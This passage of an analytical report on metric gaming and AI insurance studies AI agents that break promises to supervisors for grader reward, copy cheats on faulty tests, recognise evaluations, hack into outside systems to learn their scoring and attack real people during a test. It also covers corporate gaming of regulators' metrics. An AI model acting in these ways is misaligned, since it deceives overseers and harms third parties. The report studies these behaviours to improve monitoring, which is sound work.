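The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts in each case.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
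| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as after it saw the ones describing a grader that rewarded finishing. The documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty changed that rate greatly. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

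This is partly good news for anyone who wants to reward safe behaviour, because the late snapshot became far more honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. But that honesty might not last if the model came to believe that nobody was scoring it.

Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it more sensitive to the grader in general. Such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another, Kimi K2.5.

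It is unclear how common reward seeking is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher vigji, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of the relevant training, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual. The o3 snapshots also weren't available for deployers to buy, and safety training might have changed the result.

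Some evidence from outside these experiments suggests that agents try to find out how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

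Reinforcement learning can make any behavior that correlates with a high score more common. Suppose half of the retail agent's drafts contain an apology, and the guardrail passes 95% of drafts with one and 90% of drafts without. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of draft in proportion to their pass rates, the share with an apology will rise to 51% after one round and 75% after 20, even if apologies don't make the drafts safer.

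*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into the part caused by selection, when individuals with the trait do better or worse than others, and the part caused by changes in the trait as it is passed on. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They froze the features so that only selection could change how common each one was. A feature's correlation with reward at the start tended to predict whether it would become more or less common, but the size of the change varied.

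Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as reward seeking.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick for getting a high score, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards succeeds on every kind. The model is initially 100 times more likely to use a trick than the general strategy, and training makes a strategy 1% more likely, relative to the alternatives, each time it could succeed. After 1,000 tasks of a single kind, training has strengthened both equally, so the trick is still 100 times more likely. If the 1,000 tasks are split evenly among ten kinds,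 training has strengthened each trick only 100 times but the general strategy 1,000 times, so the general strategy is now more than 70 times as likely as any one of the tricks.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion by analysing a separate toy model. Even if reward seeking is very rare at first, varied enough training can make it dominant. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be.

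These are predictions about training, and neither the toy model nor the example shows how strong the effect is in a real system. But they suggest that the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing, training it on a wider range of cases, may not work. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what each grader will reward will score well on the new cases too, so the added training does not push it to change.

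The experiments also suggest that one lesson from the driving studies may not fully apply to AI agents. In those studies, scoring several behaviours seemed to make it harder to profit from displacement. A driver scored on seven safety factors may find it simplest to drive well. If a deployer retrains an agent to improve seven signals, the retraining will probably remove some narrow tricks, but it might also teach the agent to pay attention to whatever an insurer is scoring.

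### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat outside training. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all using released models with fixed weights. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass that test was to write code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

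When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it. A deployer could also increase cheating by telling its agents that the insurer counts blocked replies.

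Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough to increase cheating. For example, it raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

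The main exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. In any case, an insurer shouldn't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

Many agents still cheated after earlier cheats had been caught. When the record showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. An insurer that counted only accepted cheats would have judged this system almost perfectly safe.

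Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

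Warnings reduced cheating substantially. When the honest agents in a network pointed out the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, 12 if one agent gave a warning and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

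Whether the habit lasts is less certain. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those previously shown an accepted cheat broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rule was broken 39% of the time, close to the 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

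Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results in customer service could be quite different. But these results give insurers reason to doubt that a deployer's agents fail independently. Suppose 200 agents each have a 2% chance of cheating in a given week. If they can't see one another's work, about four will cheat in a typical week. If they share a record, the insurer may see many weeks with no cheating and then one in which dozens cheat, which a short monitoring period could easily miss.

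### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise a laboratory test. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests of how well they behave.

The test for reward seeking also has this problem. Højmark and colleagues report that when the prompt explicitly described a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user. Partly for this reason, they used invented documents to change the models' beliefs instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

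A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard such results are to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The *Incident Report* says AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

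AISI replayed the scenario and published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The models may have become safer, better at detecting tests, or both.

Suppose a model recognises a test in a share s of runs. Its measured attack rate is then

s × (attack rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − s) × (attack rate when it doesn't)

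The table gives three invented cases.

| | Older model | Newer model that only recognises tests more often | Newer model that is really safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it recognises the test | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack rate when it recognises the test | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Attack rate when it doesn't | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Measured attack rate | 36% | 16% | 16% |

Both newer models attack in 16% of tests, down from 36% for the older model. In ordinary use, where a model may have no reason to suspect a test, the first newer model would attack as often as the older one, while the second would attack less than half as often.

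The scores could also make the newer Claude models look more dangerous than they are, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more freely, expecting nobody to get hurt. AISI found some evidence against this explanation for Mythos 5. The model did not attack less when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. But it may not have believed what AISI told it.

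An evaluator could look only at runs in which the model didn't mention a test. In the table, this would separate the two newer models perfectly, with attack rates of 40% and 16%. But real runs that raise no suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or easier. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

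## How companies have behaved when their metrics were watched

A model that detects signs of a test can change only its own behaviour, but the company running the model can also choose which system to submit, what to count as an incident and what to tell the regulator. Companies in cyber insurance, self-driving cars, advertising and AI development have already faced such choices.

### A false answer on a cyber insurance form

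Before cyber insurers began to scan their customers' systems, they relied on questionnaires. According to Trout and colleagues, customers often answer these wrongly, either because they misunderstand or because they lie.

In April 2022, the insurer Travelers sold a policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had said that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for at least two proofs of identity. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known this was untrue, so the policy was the reward for giving the right answer.

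Criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. Travelers then discovered that ICS used multi-factor authentication on its firewall but not on its server, Browne Jacobson reports. Travelers sued in July. In August, the two companies jointly asked the court to cancel the policy from its first day, which left ICS without cover for any claim, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Because ICS agreed to the cancellation, the case ended without a finding on whether it had lied. A manager who needed a second code to get past the firewall might have answered "yes" in good faith. Either way, much of ICS's network lacked the protection claimed on the form, and Travelers found out only after the attack.

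Cancelling a policy after a loss may be a weak deterrent to false answers. Trout and colleagues note that companies often need insurance to do business at all. A company that mainly wants a certificate to show its customers can get one with a false answer. If the insurer cancels the policy after criminals attack, the company is roughly as well off as it would have been without insurance, apart from legal costs, and it has had those customers' contracts in the meantime.

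Many cyber insurers now use scans that assess an applicant's security from the outside in minutes. An applicant can't simply give a scan the wrong answer. But ICS's problem was behind its firewall, where an outside scan might not have found it. An applicant can also improve its result by fixing only what is visible from the internet.

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better risk selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims. If this is right, scans help predict which customers will have losses. But the estimate doesn't show how well scans will predict losses once customers have learned to improve their results, and there seems to be little public evidence on this.

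### Whether the best cyber insurers make their customers safer

Trout and colleagues also use cyber insurance to argue that monitoring and advice reduce losses. They compared the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quarter of the groups was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They infer that insurers get fewer and smaller claims when they underwrite carefully and help customers prevent losses.

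The comparison is weak evidence for this because it sorts insurers by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Even if all 20 insurers had identical customers and gave identical advice, some would have a better year than others. If luck alone gave their loss ratios a standard deviation of 15 points, the best five would beat the worst five by about 36 points on average. The wider gap in 2020 isn't conclusive either, because a 40% rise in every insurer's losses would have widened a gap of 53 points to 74.

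A better test is whether the same insurers do well every year, since skill should last longer than luck. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the American state regulators' organisation, publishes each large insurer's loss ratio. Eighteen groups appear in the top 20 in both NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), which covers 2023, and its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), which covers 2024. The table shows how the best and worst of these groups did from one year to the next.

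| Insurers, grouped by their 2023 results | Average loss ratio in 2023 | Average loss ratio in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five lowest loss ratios | 11.4% | 43.9% |
| Five highest loss ratios | 67.5% | 55.2% |
| Gap | 56.1 points | 11.3 points |

Four-fifths of the gap disappeared within a year. Much of that was due to one insurer, Starr, whose loss ratio went from 0% to 96%. Its cyber business may have been too new in 2023 to have produced many claims. Without Starr, the gap still shrinks by more than half, from 50 points to 22. The remainder could reflect lasting differences. Hartford, for example, had a loss ratio of about 11% in both years, and Beazley had 18% and then 9%.

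Lasting differences between insurers may also come from selection. Beazley is one of the insurers that Trout and colleagues praise for loss control, but NAIC's rankings leave out policies written by offshore insurers. Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to the United States in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Its earlier figures therefore probably covered only some of its American customers. Insurers also sell different products. Cyber cover added to another policy accounts for 55% of cyber policies but only 4% of premiums, and the rankings don't separate it from the rest.

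Prices matter too, because a loss ratio falls when premiums rise, even if claims stay the same. AIG's loss ratio on standalone cyber policies fell from 131.8% in 2021 to 47.8% in 2022, according to Carrier Management (2023). Its customers are unlikely to have become so much safer in a year. Across American insurers, total premiums rose by 50% in 2022 while the number of policies rose by 4%, so the average policy cost 44% more. With the same claims per policy, that increase would reduce a loss ratio of 68% to 47%. The market's ratio for standalone policies fell from 68% to 43%. The premium and loss ratio figures cover slightly different policies, and some customers may have bought more cover, but higher prices could explain most of the fall.

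Trout and colleagues give one piece of evidence that avoids the pricing problem. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. But insurers may have turned away the companies with the worst security, so the insured ones might have done better even without an insurer's help. Loss control may well work, as monitoring did for the drivers Jin and Vasserman studied. But Jin and Vasserman could compare the same drivers with and without monitoring, and the cyber figures don't allow a similar comparison.

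### California's disengagement reports

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report every year how far the cars had driven themselves and how many disengagements they had. The state defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving software because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over.

The state set no pass mark, but journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, so a good figure brought publicity. Some companies disliked the comparison. In a 2020 article, *The Disengagement Myth*, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued that the figure was a poor measure of whether a car was ready for commercial use.

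A self-driving car company can improve its reported miles per disengagement by testing on easier roads. Suppose its car needs help once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb. If the company splits 100,000 test miles equally between them, it will report 55 disengagements, or one every 1,800 miles. If it drives 90% of the miles in the suburb, it will report 19, or one every 5,300 miles, which is almost three times as far with the same software.

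A company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the car look safer but the tests more dangerous. The company had some discretion over what to report, because a takeover counted only if safety required it.

None of this proves that companies manipulated their reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has now abolished the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department said the reports had included precautionary and routine interventions. A company with cautious test drivers could therefore look worse than a careless one. The reports also covered only testing, so a company could stop filing them for cars it ran under a commercial permit.

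New rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead:

- total miles driven
- system failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably
- immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely
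- hard braking during tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

These measures are more specific, and some tell the DMV about stranded cars, which it had previously learned about from social media and the news. But a company still has to judge whether a malfunction caused a takeover. And a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't seem to count as immobilised.

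The braking rule counts an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Software could easily keep deceleration just below that limit, which a human driver would struggle to do. A car travelling at 35 mph needs only half a metre more to stop at 4.9 metres per second squared than at 5. A company could remove many events from its reports this way without making the car any better at anticipating hazards, and capping deceleration could be dangerous in an emergency.

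### Cruise's crash and Waymo's insurance claims

In August 2023, California let Cruise run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. New rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours instead. Smaller penalties may deter more misconduct if regulators are more willing to use them.

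On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a more innocent account of the meetings. It found that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging because they expected the video to show it. That doesn't explain why Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to the federal road safety regulator. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for those reports.

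The car had recorded the crash properly. The omission happened when people chose which part of the record to pass on, so a better sensor wouldn't have prevented it. An AI insurer would have the same problem if it received a deployer's summary of an incident instead of the underlying log.

Insurance claims are harder for a company to edit because the injured person files them. In 2024, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo published a comparison based on 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

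Waymo helped write the study and chose where its cars drove, but it couldn't improve these figures by redefining a disengagement. The main limitation is that there were only two injury claims, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. A 72% reduction would still be a large improvement, but the data provide little evidence about rare fatal crashes.

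### Scam ads that regulators searched for

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. Japanese regulators used it as a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

Meta had a lot to gain from a good result because it feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion a year.

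Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in its ad library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the rule.

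Each deletion did remove a scam, but regulators were using these searches to judge the whole platform. Suppose the platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the searches find none, but the number of scam ads on the platform falls by only 5%. Zou's polluters similarly made the air cleaner on the days when monitors were running.

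Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which hides scams the company has already removed. Its systems now recheck every ad that comes up in a search. This catches more scams, but ads that regulators look up get an extra check that other ads may not. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that removing scam ads was misleading, and said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. That is true, but regulators' searches exaggerate the improvement if Meta concentrates on ads containing the words they search for. Stone also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. This is more relevant, because users see ads without searching the library, though the number also depends on how many people bother to report a scam. Reuters'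 documents are strong evidence of what the staff did and why, but they don't show how many scams remained.

Taiwan relied on penalties instead. It ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads have since fallen by 96%. Meta's tests in places with mandatory verification found that scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only investment scams, and Taiwan had also begun scanning ads itself and collecting reports from the public.

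Some of the harm moved to other countries. When Taiwan's rules blocked an ad, Meta's systems showed it more often elsewhere, and a company document acknowledged that the harm would move with the revenue. A regulator that looked only at Taiwan would see the improvement and miss the increase abroad. An AI insurer that covers only one of a deployer's products could similarly miss harm that moves to the others.

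### Private tests behind a public leaderboard

AI developers compete for places on public rankings of their models because a high position brings publicity and customers. The best-known ranking in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. Visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that LMArena let some large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

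A company that publishes only the best of 27 scores benefits from luck, as does a deployer that submits only the best of ten test runs. If all 27 versions are equally good but chance gives their scores a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

LMArena replied that it had publicly announced its policy on private testing and that developers were free to submit more models. It also said that the researchers' simulation was wrong to treat the versions as equally good. This objection is reasonable because, if the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. A lucky score should also fall as new votes come in after the release.

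New votes don't help if a company submits a different model from the one it releases. Meta first entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. The version the public could download ranked 32nd when it was added later. Meta had described the first version as experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

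### Why these cases can't show how common gaming is

Most of these cases are public because something went wrong for the company. Criminals attacked ICS, a pedestrian was injured, and Reuters obtained Meta's documents. Accurate reporting, such as a manufacturer answering its insurance form correctly, doesn't make the news.

Cases in which companies were caught gaming a metric show that it can be done and how, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how many of its own customers will do it. Five such cases could come from 50 companies that game the metric, each with a one-in-ten chance of exposure, or from 500, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. To make the estimate, someone has to examine every company or a random sample of them, as Mu and colleagues did when they tested 1,359 air monitors and not just the one in Jersey City.

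## Which monitoring designs resist gaming

The best experiment on honest monitoring took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what would happen if someone else chose and paid the auditor.

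### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The control group kept the old system. In the other group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without notice and typically about ten days later.
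- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Factories in the control group paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, usually less than it cost to take and analyse the samples. Many auditors apparently made up their readings. The auditors reported that 93% of control factories were within the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. When the colleges took their own measurements, 59% of the factories were over the limit.

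Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors signing up doesn't fully explain the improvement, because auditing firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new system.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty control factories influence the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

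Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The changes probably depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a factory could bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

Factories had one way left to game the new system. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly just for that day. Sudarshan (2023), in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India*, says such audits may show only how factories perform when "on their best behavior".

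An AI insurer could copy most of this system by choosing and paying the auditors itself and having a second auditor repeat some of their work. In Gujarat, the higher fee added about $420 a year per factory, plus the cost of the repeat measurements.

### Monitors with and without consequences

*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of continuous monitors, which should solve the problem of the arranged visit. In the Gujarati city of Surat, the regulator required 373 factories to put sensors in their chimneys. The researchers randomised the order of installation and compared 141 factories that installed them early with 139 that did so late. Pollution did not differ significantly between the two groups, in either manual samples or the darkness of the smoke, even though nearly all the early factories still operating sent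 data to the regulator and none of the late ones did.

The most likely explanation is that the data had few consequences for the factories. The law didn't let the regulator penalise a factory for its sensor readings, and a factory could expect an inspection only after four weeks in a row among the five worst. Some late factories had also installed sensors by then, which may have changed their behaviour and hidden an effect.

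Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2024), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, later checked the regulator's own samples from 197 factories and again found no effect. Their margin of error runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 13%, so the sensors may have helped a little.

The sensors also gave factories a new way to cheat. They produce an electrical signal that someone has to convert into an amount of pollution. When factories did this calibration themselves, the readings were consistently lower than earlier inspections had suggested. Independent specialists repeated the calibration and found that true emissions were much higher. A deployer could cheat in the same way when setting a guardrail's threshold.

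In 2019, the regulator made the readings affect what factories paid. It randomly moved 162 of 318 factories into a market where they needed a permit for every kilogram of particles they emitted. The others had the same sensors but stayed under the old rules. In the final version of their paper on the market, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) report that factories in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market, only 66% had met the old limits. Factories in the market emitted 20–30% less than the control group.

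Part of that reduction came from a stricter overall limit. The figure also relies on sensor readings, so successful tampering would look like cleaner air. Still, the contrast with the earlier trial suggests that an insurer shouldn't expect much from collecting telemetry it never acts on.

The regulator also enforced the rules early. A working-paper version of Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) describes a factory that emitted more than three times what its permits allowed and hadn't paid the required deposit. The regulator ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a penalty more than ten times the cost of the permits it needed.

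### Logs in which gaps cost money

American air monitors could miss up to a quarter of their readings without penalty. In Surat's market, missing data cost factories money because the regulator filled each gap with an estimate, which became harsher as more data went missing.

| Share of the week's data received | Emissions assumed for the missing time |
|---|---|
| Over 95% | The factory's average that week |
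| 80–95% | A level that it exceeded only a quarter of the time that week |
| 50–80% | A level that it exceeded only a tenth of the time that week |
| 1–50% | A level that it exceeded only a tenth of the time in the three months before the permit period |
| Under 1% | 8.08 kg an hour, more than twice the average factory's rate before the market |

Factories in the market sent more complete data than those in the control group, especially at the start. The rule has a small loophole. A factory could lose up to 5% of a week's data, about eight hours, and pay only for average emissions for those hours, so it would save money by losing the data from its eight dirtiest hours.

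Missing data also makes the trial's results less certain. Under the pessimistic assumption that the market group's missing hours were as dirty as a factory's worst tenth of hours, while the control group's were average, the estimated reduction would shrink from about 25% to 10% and would no longer be statistically significant.

An AI deployer's log needs protection against missing entries and later changes. A standard method is to give each entry a number and a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every code after it. If the deployer sends its latest code to the insurer every hour, it can't rewrite last month's log without the insurer noticing. This method takes little computing power and doesn't depend on the deployer's honesty.

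This prevents tampering after the event, but it can't show that an entry was true when the deployer wrote it or that every conversation reached the log. The insurer needs a second record to check those things, preferably one the deployer keeps for another purpose. If a retailer's payment system shows 40,000 refunds by its AI agent and the log contains only 36,000, 4,000 are missing from the log. The insurer could treat them as the Surat regulator treated missing hours.

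Trout and colleagues want insurers to require detailed logs for investigating claims, because without them an insurer has little evidence beyond the customer's own account. A deployer that already keeps logs for claims would pay little extra to use them for pricing.

### Data from someone else

A model provider that supplies the data isn't neutral, because the deployer is its customer, just as the factory was the auditor's customer in Gujarat. A bad record could also be evidence that the provider's model is at fault, which might matter in a lawsuit.

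An insurer can't assign model providers at random, because the deployer has built its product on a particular model. It can still copy other parts of the Gujarat system by paying the provider a flat fee for the data itself, instead of having the deployer pay, and by checking some of the records against its own testers' conversations with the agent. The experiment supports independent checking in general, but it applies to model providers only by analogy.

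### Tests that look like ordinary use

An unannounced test is useful only if neither the deployer nor the model can recognise it. The safest approach is for testers to pose as customers, using the usual channels and making typical requests. This makes it harder for a deployer to submit a more cautious version of its agent for testing, and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The evidence comes partly from Gujarat, where the repeat measurements were unannounced, and partly from the road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

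Better audit questions alone may do little to prevent gaming. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues studied audits of companies that may change their models to mislead the auditor. They proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions can beat random sampling. Their proof concerns measures such as whether a model treats different groups equally, but the reason applies more widely, because a flexible model can give good answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask and behave differently on others.

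The auditor also needs to know that the model under test is the one customers use. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin showed in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that repeated outputs can reveal a substitution. They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different outputs from the versions Meta had published. Companies often compress models to save money, so a difference needn't be dishonest, but an earlier test result may not apply to the compressed version.

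So the auditor mainly needs a random sample of real conversations. Suppose 0.2% of a retailer's conversations contain an incident, such as a promised refund that company policy doesn't allow, and half of these never enter the log. One conversation in 1,000 then contains an unlogged incident. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none is

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

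One unlogged incident doesn't prove that the retailer is cheating. An honest retailer that overlooks one incident in ten would still have a 45% chance of at least one unlogged incident in the sample. The sample is also too small to estimate the share of missing incidents precisely. If the auditor finds six incidents and three are missing from the log, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

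Paying a person $60 an hour to read 3,000 of the conversations, at two minutes each, costs $6,000. An AI system could read them more cheaply, but it might miss the same problems that the retailer's agent misses, particularly if both use the same model.

### Hidden and changing metrics

An insurer could measure 12 things and choose four at random at the end of each quarter to set the premium. Deployers would then have less reason to concentrate on a few measures and neglect the rest. The support for this is mostly theoretical, and even in theory, hiding which measures will count works only in some conditions, such as when penalties are high.

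The main objection to a secret rule is that it's unfair. A deployer that doesn't know the rule can't check whether the insurer applied it correctly, and may not know what to fix. A large company with several policies, or a broker with hundreds of clients, can work out the rule by comparing premiums, but a small company can't.

Keeping the sample secret is easier to justify than keeping the rules secret. The insurer could publish what counts as an incident and how much each one costs the deployer, but not say which conversations it will read. Afterwards it could show the deployer the conversations that affected the premium, so that the deployer can dispute mistakes.

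### Small weights and regular recalibration

According to the economic theory of manipulable data, signals that deployers can easily change should get less weight. For example, the insurer could let a signal from the deployer's own dashboard change the premium by only a few percent, and let outside measurements change it more.

The insurer should also check regularly whether deployers with good scores have fewer claims. If they don't, the insurer can give the signal less weight or drop it. This limits how long deployers can benefit from gaming, but doesn't prevent it. Tesla's revisions of its driving score are a precedent.

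Recalibration works only for losses that happen fairly often. Suppose an insurer sees no disasters in n conversations and wants to know how high the true rate, p, could be. The highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce no disasters only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 conversations without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. To show that it is no higher than one in 10 million, the insurer would need about 30 million disaster-free conversations. A retailer with two million conversations a year would take 15 years to provide them, and would probably replace its model many times before then.

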